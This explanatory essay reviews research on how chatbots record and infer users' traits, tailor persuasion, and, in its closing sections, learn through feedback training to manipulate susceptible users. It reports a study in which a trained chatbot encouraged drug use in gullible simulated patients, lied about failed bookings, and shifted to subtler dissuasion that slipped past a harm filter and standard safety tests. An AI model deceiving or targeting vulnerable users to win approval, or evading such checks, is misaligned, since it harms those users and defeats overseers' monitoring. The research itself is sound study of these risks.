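ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes about a user and uses them in later conversations. Users can read and delete these notes. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 of them. The data came from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested it under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and donated it. Sixty-five of these users had at least one note.

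ChatGPT saved 96% of the notes without a request that the researchers could detect. They searched the message before each note for wording such as "remember" or "add to memory" and found it in only 84 cases. The search may have missed some requests, because the example phrases they give are all in English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But it would need to have missed hundreds to change the overall finding. OpenAI's help pages say that ChatGPT may save useful details without the user asking.

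Dash and colleagues identified the psychological notes using seven categories from research on how people understand each other's minds: emotions, desires, intentions, beliefs, knowledge, perceptions, and the understanding of non-literal language. OpenAI's GPT-4o checked each note against the categories, then reviewed its answers and removed any that the note didn't support. It found at least one category in 52% of the notes. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and they agreed with each other 96% of the time and with the model 93% of the time.

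Those figures are good, but high agreement is easy to reach on rare categories. Only about 1% of all notes involved non-literal language, so a labeller who never used that category would still be right about 99% of the time. The model did worse at spotting what the GDPR counts as personal data, agreeing with the researchers 74% of the time. It labelled 28% of the notes as personal data. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive details such as health information unless the user asks, but 35% of participants had such details in their notes.

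Nearly three-quarters of the psychological notes recorded a desire, a broad category that includes any preference, wish or goal. When one user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, ChatGPT noted that he wanted to improve his energy levels through his diet, which was clear from his request. Other notes are much more revealing. ChatGPT noted that one user feels lonely at times despite having friends and family, and that another relies heavily on its advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

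Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the notes are grounded in what users said, but this figure measures how many of a note's words appear anywhere in the user's past messages and notes. A long history will contain most common words. In a more informative test, GPT-4o classified 77% of the notes as things users had said outright or in other words, 14% as following logically from what they had said, and 9% as having weak or no support. Some of the 9% may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. Others went slightly beyond what the user had said, such as a note that a user likes Nirvana, based on a request for "bands like Nirvana".

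The study didn't test whether ChatGPT's notes help it influence anyone. The notes do shape its replies, and OpenAI has matched ads to users' past chats. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewords a prompt to reveal less about the user, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 prompts, ChatGPT gave similar answers to the original and reworded versions. Rewording may suit people who only want information, but someone who writes "I really need to" may also be hoping for encouragement.

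### Stable traits and passing states

Most of these notes describe what psychologists call characteristic adaptations, which include a person's goals, plans and values. Psychologists often treat personality traits and temporary states as ends of a continuum, with these adaptations in between. Traits such as neuroticism change slowly over a lifetime, while states such as panic or boredom may pass within the hour. For example, someone could be fairly nervous all their life, spend two years afraid of failing in a new career, and panic on the morning of one interview.

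ChatGPT's notes tend towards the middle of this range. They contain far more desires and intentions than emotions and perceptions, which fits OpenAI's policy of saving details that will stay useful.

Knowing a person's goals would help a persuader decide what to offer, and knowing the person's current state would help decide when to offer it. Knowing their traits might help with wording offers for years to come, though researchers dispute whether fitting messages to personality works at all. Knowledge of a person's state goes out of date fastest, so a system needs to sense it during the conversation.

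### How well models guess personality

An AI system can record what a user says and also infer things the user never stated. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager about sick leave. She hasn't described her health, her role or how she gets on with the manager, but a language model can make a plausible guess at all three. Personality is harder to guess, but researchers can check the guesses against questionnaires.

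*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Three models, from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, estimated each person's Big Five scores from the transcripts. The researchers compared these estimates with scores from a ten-item questionnaire that 518 of the participants had completed in full.

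The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. If scores follow a bell curve, a model this accurate could tell which of two random people is more conscientious about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. No model got above 0.15 on any other trait, and Meta's did slightly worse than chance on extraversion and neuroticism. The models also tended to fail to identify people with low scores, especially on conscientiousness and agreeableness, so a seller looking for careless buyers would overlook many of them.

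When the researchers ran an OpenAI model again on the same interviews, its answers barely changed. A company could mistake this consistency for accuracy, but a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

Chatbots guess personality more accurately when they ask the right questions. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each trait. The chatbot asked, for example, whether they would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A second model then scored the transcripts. The scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire, from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. Correlations of that size mean the model would rank two people in the same order as the questionnaire roughly 62% to 70% of the time.

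With so few participants, these figures are very uncertain. The true correlation for agreeableness could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Still, the figures are in line with earlier work that Matšenas and colleagues cite, which found correlations of about 0.3 from Facebook posts and 0.37 from job interviews. The weak results from the 2025 interviews may be partly due to the small models and the very short questionnaire, and the best models of late 2026 might do better.

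Neither study used ordinary chatbot histories, so it is unclear how much a company could learn about personality from requests for recipes or help with spreadsheets. But a company could have its chatbot ask questions meant to draw out personality. "Tell me about a recent mistake you made", one of the questions designed to reveal neuroticism, would sound normal coming from a careers coach or a companion app.

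### How people react to the guesses

People aren't good at judging how accurate these profiles are. Participants in the guided conversations rated the chatbot's profile and the questionnaire's profile about equally accurate, roughly 4 out of 5, even though the two profiles differed noticeably on agreeableness and extraversion.

Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that used a language model to draw inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories, then showed them the results. Participants rated 215 of these inferences. They chose half themselves, and the tool added others that it classified as especially sensitive. Participants judged 77% of the inferences accurate and rated their comfort at 4 out of 5 on average. Most were more curious than upset.

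However, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. They were least comfortable with those that were both intrusive and surprising, which had an average comfort rating of 1.7. One participant read that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute it, but she hadn't expected anyone to work it out from her earlier chats. Other conclusions were wrong. In one case, the AI mistook a detail in a pasted job description for a fact about the user.

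Comfort also depended on who would use the information. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside services that act on the user's behalf. OpenAI's ads fall between the first two, because OpenAI does the matching and advertisers don't see the chats. The study probably understates people's discomfort, since anyone who agrees to put their whole chat history through a researcher's tool is likely to be fairly relaxed about privacy. It also tested only what a model can infer from a chat history, so it doesn't show what OpenAI infers.

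### A chatbot that received heart rate and pupil size

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive when it secretly receives signals that people can't control, such as the width of their pupils. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset with a heart-rate sensor and eye cameras. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they had picked on subjects such as social media or the cost of living.

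In two of the conversations, the chatbot received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with their resting averages. It also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two, it had neither. Participants had one conversation of each kind before the researchers told them about the sensing, and one of each afterwards.

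Before participants learned about the sensing, they rated the sensing chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. The difference is big, but even the higher rating is below the middle of the scale. People shifted their opinions at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing, compared with 12 of 46 without. On average, sensing added 0.57 points of movement on a seven-point scale, but the plausible range is 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be tiny or large. The opinion figures also include conversations from both before and after the disclosure, so they don't isolate the effect of hidden sensing.

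After participants were told about the sensing, it added only 0.33 points to rated persuasiveness, which could be chance. Telling people may have protected them, but the disclosure always came halfway through, so the smaller effect could also be because people were tired by the third conversation or had used up their favourite topics. Opinions did not clearly move less after the disclosure, though a study this small could easily miss a difference. One participant knew about the sensing at that point but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

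The added instructions make the main result harder to interpret, because a chatbot told to consider someone's feelings might argue differently regardless of their pulse. Wei and colleagues had looked at this in a pilot, in which four researchers judged whether the chatbot's replies had adapted to the user's emotion. The table shows how often they said yes.

| | Instructed to use the signals | Not instructed |
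|---|---|---|
| **Received signals** | 99.6% | 2.8% |
| **Received no signals** | 15.1% | 7.1% |

In the pilot, the chatbot's replies visibly changed only when it had both the sensor data and the instructions. But the pilot didn't measure persuasion or show that the chatbot inferred anyone's feelings correctly. Pupils widen in dim light and with mental effort as well as with emotion. A model that receives a spike in heart rate may classify the person as anxious and adopt a soothing tone, even if they aren't anxious. A better control would have kept the instructions and fed the chatbot someone else's heart rate. If the chatbot had been just as persuasive, the sensor data would have done no more than prompt a change in style.

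Some evidence suggests that the chatbot's style mattered. With sensing on, an average of 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off, and conversations were slightly shorter. If people were persuaded because the chatbot made more statements and asked fewer questions, a chatbot could do the same without a headset.

Wei and colleagues recommend an indicator that always shows when an agent is using body signals, a log for auditors, and a mode that removes both the data and the instructions for using it. Removing both matters because a company could otherwise truthfully say it had switched off the sensors while its chatbot went on guessing at people's feelings from their voices or words.

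### Rosenberg's thermostat

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, argues that the main danger of such systems lies in how they respond to what they sense. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. Rosenberg asks what happens when a person takes the place of the room and a sponsor's aim takes the place of the target temperature. The system would then:

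1. try to influence the person
2. detect their reaction
3. adjust its tactics
4. repeat until it gets the result it wants

In Rosenberg's example, a man who wants a new car sits in a coffeehouse wearing augmented-reality glasses, which add computer-generated images to his view. The glasses show him a lifelike couple at the next table, chatting about the car they have just bought. When they mention the engine, sensors detect that his attention rises, so they talk about performance. When his attention fades, they change the subject. He never speaks to them and may not know that they aren't real.

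This is an argument about what could happen, and the headset experiment tests only part of it. That chatbot adjusted after each reply, but its only measure of whether people were being persuaded was what they said aloud. A system that learned over months which tactics had worked on a particular person would be much closer to what Rosenberg fears.

Rosenberg's most direct proposal is to ban real-time feedback loops in which AI agents try to maximise their persuasive effect. But any conversation is a feedback loop, so read literally, the ban would cover every sales chatbot that responds to what customers say. The persuasive e-book chatbot, for example, could detect a shopper's objection that a novel sounded too long and adjust its pitch without any sensors. A narrower ban on using involuntary signals to persuade people would be easier to defend, because shoppers choose to voice an objection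 but don't choose to reveal their pulse. Rosenberg also wants limits on the use of emotional data and a duty to tell people when a device is monitoring their reactions, but the headset study gives little reason to think that telling them is enough.

### Sky Betting's customer profiles

A feedback loop can be slow and work without a chatbot. In England, a recovered gambling addict known only as RTM sued the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming over its marketing to him between 2017 and 2019. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*, which draws partly on his lawyers' account, reports that he lost more than £45,000 over ten years.

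The company kept about 500 data points on each customer, such as their favourite time of day for gambling and whether they were "high value", and updated them continuously. It used this data to build "propensity models", which predict what a customer will do next. One estimated how likely customers who bet before matches were to bet during them. Others predicted which bingo players would try side games, or flagged customers with "abnormally high activity" on a product so that the company could improve its offers to them. RTM received a great many emails offering bonuses, suggesting new products and reminding him of what he could have won.

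The scoring was automated, but the marketing team used the predictions to decide which customers to encourage. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, also lists a "safer-gambling suppression mechanism", presumably meant to stop marketing to people at risk, among the systems allegedly involved.

None of these models had to recognise addiction. A model that predicts who will respond to a bonus may pick out people who can't stop gambling, even if no one has labelled them as addicted. A betting company's predictions are also easier to check than a chatbot's guess about neuroticism, because the company soon sees whether the customer places the bet. That bet then becomes data for the next prediction.

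### What the English courts decided

The central issue in the case was consent, which under data protection law must be a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of what the person wants. Warby (2026), in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, writes that RTM clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner in April 2017. According to the company's records, he turned on marketing that July, and in April 2018 he ticked boxes to say that he had read and accepted its new terms. RTM said that he hadn't read the privacy policy, and that if he ticked anything, it was to make the material go away.

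In 2025, the High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, ruled that the company had acted unlawfully because his gambling problem had impaired his decisions and his consent wasn't free enough to count. She accepted that he had wanted the marketing and "even perhaps craved it". His case is an extreme example of the gap between what people choose and what is good for them.

The Court of Appeal's official summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026) explains why three judges overturned that ruling on April 21, 2026. They held that the test of consent is objective. A company must prove that the person signaled agreement through an action, such as ticking a box, and that it asked in a way that left them free to choose, informed, and clear about what they were agreeing to. It doesn't have to prove what the person was thinking, and their vulnerability is irrelevant to whether they consented.

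Lord Justice Warby's main worry was that the High Court's test was uncertain. It implied a scale for the quality of someone's consent but included no way to measure it and no threshold, and a company could never be sure that a customer who ticked a box was thinking clearly. Warby also thought Parliament, not judges, should fill gaps in the protection of problem gamblers. The company and the UK's data protection regulator had suggested a compromise, in which vulnerability would count if the company knew or should have known about it. Warby rejected that too, because it would also depend on what was in people's minds.

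The concern about uncertainty is reasonable for an ordinary website with a cookie banner, but less persuasive for a company that keeps 500 data points on each customer to predict their behaviour. However, the judges were interpreting one word in a law that covers both, and Warby suggested that vulnerability could matter elsewhere in that law.

The appeal also corrected the account of how the profiling worked. RTM had argued that the company used cookies to track him and target its marketing. According to the evidence, the company built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, and nothing showed that cookie data had shaped the emails and offers he complained about. Requiring consent for cookies therefore does little to limit this kind of profiling, since a betting company inevitably knows what its customers bet.

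RTM's gambling problem falls somewhere between a trait and a state. It lasted far longer than a mood, but he had overcome it by early 2019. A rule that protected only stable traits could miss it, and a list of protected vulnerabilities, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, would have to be broad enough to include it.

The Court of Appeal didn't decide whether the marketing made RTM gamble more, and it sent the case back to the High Court with several of his claims still open, including that the company used his data unfairly. Warby wrote that using someone's data might be unfair if a company knew, or should have known, that something had compromised their ability to choose. The company's lawyers had already accepted that its commercial interests couldn't justify marketing to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler. The High Court hadn't found that the company had such grounds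 in RTM's case. But a company whose software flags "abnormally high activity" to send better offers may struggle to argue that it couldn't have noticed a problem.

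## Whether messages fitted to personality persuade more

Sky Betting predicted customers' behavior from their past bets, without needing to know their personalities. Many fears about AI manipulation assume instead that an advertiser who knows someone is an introvert can write a message that works better on introverts. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica made this idea notorious by using Facebook data from 50 million voters to target ads in the 2016 US presidential election, as Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) recount in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. That notoriety is little evidence of whether the method works, and the best-known evidence that it does came a year later, from ads for make-up and mobile games.

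### Three campaigns on Facebook

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran three campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people (*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, 2017). Facebook let advertisers select users by what they had "liked", but not by personality. The researchers used a database of people's likes and their scores on a 100-item personality questionnaire to work out which likes went with which traits. Liking "Stargate", for example, suggested introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" suggested extraversion.

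The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for a week. Some ads suited introverts and others suited extraverts, and the researchers aimed each kind at both audiences. When the ad matched the audience, 151 women per million bought something, compared with 98 per million when it didn't. That is 54% more purchases, and the advertising cost per purchase was about £8 instead of £13.

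The second campaign, for a crossword app, matched ads to people's openness. People who saw a matching ad were 38% more likely to click and 31% more likely to install the app. The third promoted a puzzle game to an audience that tended to be introverted. The company's usual ad began "Ready? FIRE!", and the tailored one began "Phew! Hard day?" The tailored ad got 0.37% of the people it reached to install the game, compared with 0.32% for the usual ad.

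The paper's summary reports up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases, but these figures come from different campaigns. The increase in clicks came from the crossword app campaign, and the increase in purchases came from the beauty campaign, where matching messages to personality made no difference to clicks.

The first two campaigns also compared an ad that fitted its audience with one written for the opposite personality. A company's real alternative is to show everyone its best ad, and the published counts allow a rough version of that comparison. The beauty ads for introverts sold fairly well to extraverts too. Showing them to everyone would have produced about 136 purchases per million, so matching added only about 15. In the crossword campaign, the ad for people low in openness did at least as well as the other ad with both audiences, so matching gained nothing over it. (Picking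 the best ad after seeing the results flatters it slightly.)

### Who saw which ad

A more basic objection is that Facebook didn't assign viewers to ads at random. As *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains, an advertiser can run two ads side by side, but the platform still chooses which users see each one based on its content. Suppose the beauty ad for extraverts gets most of its clicks from students, so Facebook's software shows it mainly to them. If students buy less make-up whatever ad they see, the ad will look like a poor match for introverts when the difference is in who saw it.

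Matz and colleagues found that their results held after they adjusted for age, which addresses one version of this problem. Each set of beauty ads also sold more to the audience it was written for. If Facebook had simply found keener shoppers for one set, that set should have sold more to both audiences. However, software could still produce this pattern if it chose viewers separately for each combination of ad and audience.

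Another odd result is that matching increased purchases but not clicks. About 4.6% of the women who clicked on a matching ad bought something, compared with 3.0% of those who clicked on a mismatched one. A matching ad may have put women in the right mood to buy, or the two kinds of ad may have attracted different kinds of shopper. Either explanation fits the campaign's results.

Other critics, Sharp and colleagues, argued that the findings refute psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) rejected this in *Reply to Sharp et al* and called the effects robust. The effects may well be real, but repeating the campaigns on Facebook wouldn't settle the matter unless researchers could control who saw each ad.

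### Ads that ChatGPT wrote

In an online experiment, researchers can control who reads which message, and language models have made tailored messages almost free to write. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested such messages in a series of experiments with 1,788 people in total. The prompts were very simple. For example, the researchers asked GPT-3 for one iPhone ad aimed at someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another aimed at someone "reserved and quiet".

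In one experiment, 471 people compared pairs of ads written for opposite personalities and said which was more effective. For each standard deviation increase in extraversion, people's preference for the ad aimed at extraverts rose by 0.29 standard deviations. The increase was 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.16 for openness and zero for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had tailored the ads to different personalities made no clear difference. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a similar result for political ads matched to openness, which is consistent with the failure of warnings about slanted autocomplete.

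People can prefer one of two contrasting ads without being persuaded by it. In an experiment where people saw several ads and could compare them, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted offered $33 more for the iPhone in the extraverted ad. In a later, stricter experiment, each of 320 people saw only one of the iPhone ads. They still rated it as more effective when it matched their extraversion, but they weren't clearly willing to pay more for the phone.

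Most of these experiments compared tailored ads with each other. The last one, with 297 people, also used generic ads. ChatGPT received each person's most distinctive trait and wrote them an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers. The paper concludes that personalised messages are more influential than generic ones. But the generic ads were a fairly weak comparison, because the prompt for them was only for "a short ad", not the most persuasive one ChatGPT could write.

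### A stronger generic message

Hackenburg and Margetts asked GPT-4 to write the most persuasive arguments it could, each about 200 words long, on four political issues, such as sanctions on China and support for NATO. They tested the arguments in a study of 8,587 people in the United States. Some people read an argument tailored to between one and nine facts about them, such as their age, religion and party. Others read one tailored to false facts, one written for people in general, or nothing.

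The general argument raised support for GPT-4's position by 6.2 percentage points compared with reading nothing, the correctly tailored one by 4.8 points and the wrongly tailored one by 3.1. The gap between the first two could be due to chance, but the general argument was clearly better on China and NATO. Tailoring to nine facts worked no better than tailoring to one.

One explanation is that the best argument for an issue depends more on the issue than on the reader. Another is that GPT-4 wrote for a stereotype, so a message meant for religious Republicans aged 60 may put off many of them. Matz, Teeny and colleagues found a related problem in pilot tests. When they gave ChatGPT a full personality profile, it piled up references to each trait, so they used only one trait per person.

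This experiment didn't test personality, so it doesn't directly contradict the iPhone results. Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into it. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that it wasn't conclusive and said they expected other experiments to find an advantage.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that neither tailoring a message nor letting people discuss the issue with the model was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), another study involving Hackenburg, found that personalisation had a small effect compared with other ways of making a chatbot persuasive, such as further training and better prompts. If so, a company that wants to persuade people may gain more from improving its model than from collecting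 their psychological profiles.

### Newer tests on phones and charities

In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues asked 400 people to each rate a one-line phone ad, written by GPT-3.5 or a human, that targeted either openness or neuroticism. People high in openness who saw GPT-3.5's openness ad rated their interest in buying at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for everyone else who saw it. But this compares different people reading the same ad, and open people may be keener on new phones anyway. The openness ads were also more popular in general, as 58% of participants chose one of the two when shown all four ads together.

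Neuroticism raises the most obvious worry, that an advertiser could frighten nervous people into buying. Yet people high in neuroticism were, if anything, less interested in buying after reading GPT-3.5's ad for them (3.77, against 4.15 for others), though this could be chance. Matz, Teeny and colleagues left neuroticism out of their tests because a reassuring message would appeal to nervous and calm people alike. These studies provide very little evidence that ads can exploit nervousness, but a one-line phone ad is a mild way to try.

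Donation appeals are a better test because they involve real money. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six short posts from cancer charities and let them donate any part of a 10-cent bonus. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and humans wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religion, and some suited a very different reader.

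In the first study, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, the average tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus and the average generic post 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Caffier and colleagues suggest that the tailoring was better the second time because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. But GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both studies, so its tailoring can't have improved. Readers in the second study also rated its tailored and generic posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7. The results give little reason to think that AI tailoring raises donations.

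A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, would normally help to resolve such conflicts. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found seven suitable studies with 17,422 participants, but only one had used personalisation. This is partly because it included only studies that compared AI with human persuaders, which excluded experiments that compared one AI message with another. Its main result, that models and humans are about equally persuasive, does not show whether tailoring helps.

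### Why the results conflict

The table shows the main comparisons.

| Test | Message fitted to | Compared with | Effect of fitting the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty ads on Facebook | Extraversion, guessed from a like | Ads for the opposite personality | 54% more purchases, no more clicks |
| Crossword ads | Openness, guessed from a like | An ad for the opposite personality | 31% more installs |
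| iPhone ads, one per person | Extraversion, from a questionnaire | An ad for the opposite personality | Higher ratings, no clear change in price offered |
| Political arguments | One to nine facts about the reader | GPT-4's best general argument | 1.4 points less persuasion, possibly chance |
| Donation appeals, first study | Age, gender, politics and religion | Generic appeals | No clear gain |
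| Donation appeals, second study | Age, gender, politics and religion | Generic appeals | 2.6 points more of the bonus |

Findings probably conflict mostly because studies compare tailored messages with different alternatives. Tailoring looks most effective against a message written for people with the opposite personality, but part of that gap may arise because mismatching makes a message less persuasive. In both donation studies, readers found GPT-4.5's mismatched posts less persuasive than its generic ones. To measure what an advertiser would gain by learning about people's personalities, a study must compare tailored messages with a good generic one.

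Matching messages to people's openness or extraversion produced gains fairly consistently, whereas matching them to agreeableness or neuroticism didn't. Details such as age and party are much easier to get than personality traits, but they may be less useful for choosing the tone of an ad.

Most of the experiments also used profiles built from people's own answers to questionnaires or direct questions. A company would often have to infer personality instead, and language models do this poorly from ordinary conversation. Some people would then get a message meant for a different personality, which could cancel out a small gain. Matz and colleagues argue that better profiles would produce larger effects than their Facebook campaigns did, because a single like is a crude guide to personality. That is plausible if the original effects were real, but the researchers chose the likes associated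 with the most extreme scores, so their audiences may have been unusually easy to tell apart.

A profile could be more or less useful in a conversation, because a chatbot has more chances to use it but can also learn what it needs by asking. The persuasive e-book chatbots connected books to shoppers' tastes without any personality test. The meta-analysis included only one personalised study, a set of debates. By Meguellati and colleagues' account, GPT-4 beat human opponents about two-thirds of the time when it had demographic details about the person it was persuading. That win rate doesn't show whether the details made GPT-4 more persuasive than it would have been without them.

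### A small average across a million people

Even a tiny advantage could be worth having for a company with enough customers. Suppose a betting company emails a million people, and a tailored email makes them lose an average of £1 more over the next month than its best general email would. The company gains £1 million. Each customer may have lost an extra £1, which few would notice. But the average would be the same if the email seriously harmed 1,000 customers, who each lost an extra £1,000, while the other 999,000 lost no more than they would have anyway.

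A large enough randomised trial can measure the tailored email's average effect, but not its effect on any one customer, because nobody can both receive and not receive the email in the same month. The trial could still show signs that the email badly affects a few customers, since the group that received it should then contain more people with very large losses. But in a group of 1,000, only about one person would be badly affected, and their losses would look like ordinary bad luck. The company has records on all its customers, so it would have a much better chance of noticing.

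The beauty campaign is a real example of a concentrated effect. A purchase is all or nothing, so if matching caused the 53 extra purchases per million, it affected the purchases of very few of the people who saw the ads. The figures don't show whether the women who responded were especially easy to influence or happened to need makeup at the time.

Researchers can also compare groups they identify in advance. Hackenburg and Margetts found that the effect of tailoring did not differ by gender, education or party, but tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over significantly more than younger people. They checked several characteristics, so one such difference could easily be due to chance. A study would have to recruit enough people who were, for instance, in debt, recently bereaved or struggling with gambling to find out whether tailoring is much more dangerous for a vulnerable minority.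 The experiments on tailored messages recruited ordinary members of online survey panels.

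## How training on user approval can single out susceptible users

A company that trains an AI system to win users' approval can end up exploiting its most vulnerable users without trying to find them. This training usually uses reinforcement learning. The system produces replies, each reply gets a score, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the system to give more replies like the ones that scored well. The score may come from a paid rater, another AI model or a user who clicks a thumbs-up button, and it doesn't record why anyone liked the reply.

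Suppose a chatbot can answer honestly or manipulatively. Everyone gives the honest reply 0.5. The manipulative reply gets 1 from the 2% of users who fall for it and −1 from the other 98%. The chatbot's average score is then:

- **Manipulating everyone:** 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.96
- **Honest with everyone:** 0.50
- **Manipulating only the 2%:** 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51

Training therefore favours targeting the 2%, provided the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. It doesn't have to do this perfectly. Compared with honesty, manipulating a susceptible user raises the rating by 0.5 and manipulating anyone else lowers it by 1.5, so targeting raises the average rating if more than three-quarters of the people manipulated are susceptible. The company would see its average rating go from 0.50 to 0.51 and might reasonably think the chatbot had become slightly better.

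### A therapy chatbot and its simulated patients

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, seem to have been the first to show a language model learning to do this. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, in four settings:

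- **Therapy.** The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes encouragement.
- **Booking.** The user wants a flight or similar, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see.
- **Advice.** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rates the chatbot partly on how it went.
- **Politics.** The user asks a question that reveals their opinion, and likes agreement.

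At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and theft, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the drawbacks of risky choices, and agreeing with extreme political views.

Most real therapy patients probably don't want encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers then made only some of the simulated patients susceptible. Background information at the start of each conversation implied that susceptible patients were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of patients were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those patients while giving the rest appropriate advice. The targeting also appeared when the background cue didn't mention gullibility.

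Carroll's (2024) talk about the experiment, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, describes a simulated user called Pedro, whose methamphetamine addiction is recorded in the chatbot's memory. Real chatbots store comparable details. ChatGPT, for example, saved a note that one user relied heavily on its advice.

The study's main weakness is its simulated users. The researchers decided that some patients would reward terrible advice and gave the chatbot a way to recognise them. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such people exist and are recognisable, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues also call the advice setting unrealistic, because the simulated users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. But they found similar harmful behaviour in larger models from Google, and point out that repeatedly training such a chatbot on real patients could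 be unethical.

### Safeguards that made the problem harder to see

The researchers tried having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filtering model was worse at recognising this as harmful.

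Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to protect the simulated therapy patients, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's results on standard safety tests, which could give a company false confidence. The model that targeted 2% of patients also scored no differently from the original model on these tests, which measured flattery and toxic language but didn't include the patient backgrounds that set off the harmful replies.

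### What real users reward

Meta has trained a chatbot on the approval of real users, measured by the heart emojis that people leave on about one in 1,000 replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train the chatbot. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a chatbot trained with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the usual version, and one with a larger weight received 28% more. The helpfulness scores of these two versions fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

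The chatbots became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbots also started saying goodbye too much, because people often leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the usual version to 2.0% and 2.8% in the other two. Companion apps, by contrast, send messages urging users to stay, and a company that rewarded long conversations instead of hearts might well end up with chatbots that do the same.

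Han and colleagues showed that a very small amount of feedback can change the replies everyone gets. An increase from 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies counted as a 28% improvement. They didn't report whether the chatbot treated susceptible people differently, so their test isn't evidence of targeting.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on whether people reward replies that may harm them. The study used automated tools to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for exchanges that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, which could distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. In others,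 it wrote messages for users to send to romantic partners. Some users later regretted sending them, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports the assumption behind the therapy experiment that some people approve of replies that are bad for them. However, people choose whether to leave a rating, so raters may not be typical users. Some may also want someone else to decide for them.

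About one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, and these conversations tended to have more potential for harm. This could be because Claude treats vulnerable people worse or because they ask for this kind of help more often. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind that scores replies during training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the reply with more potential for harm higher.

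### Where flattery comes from

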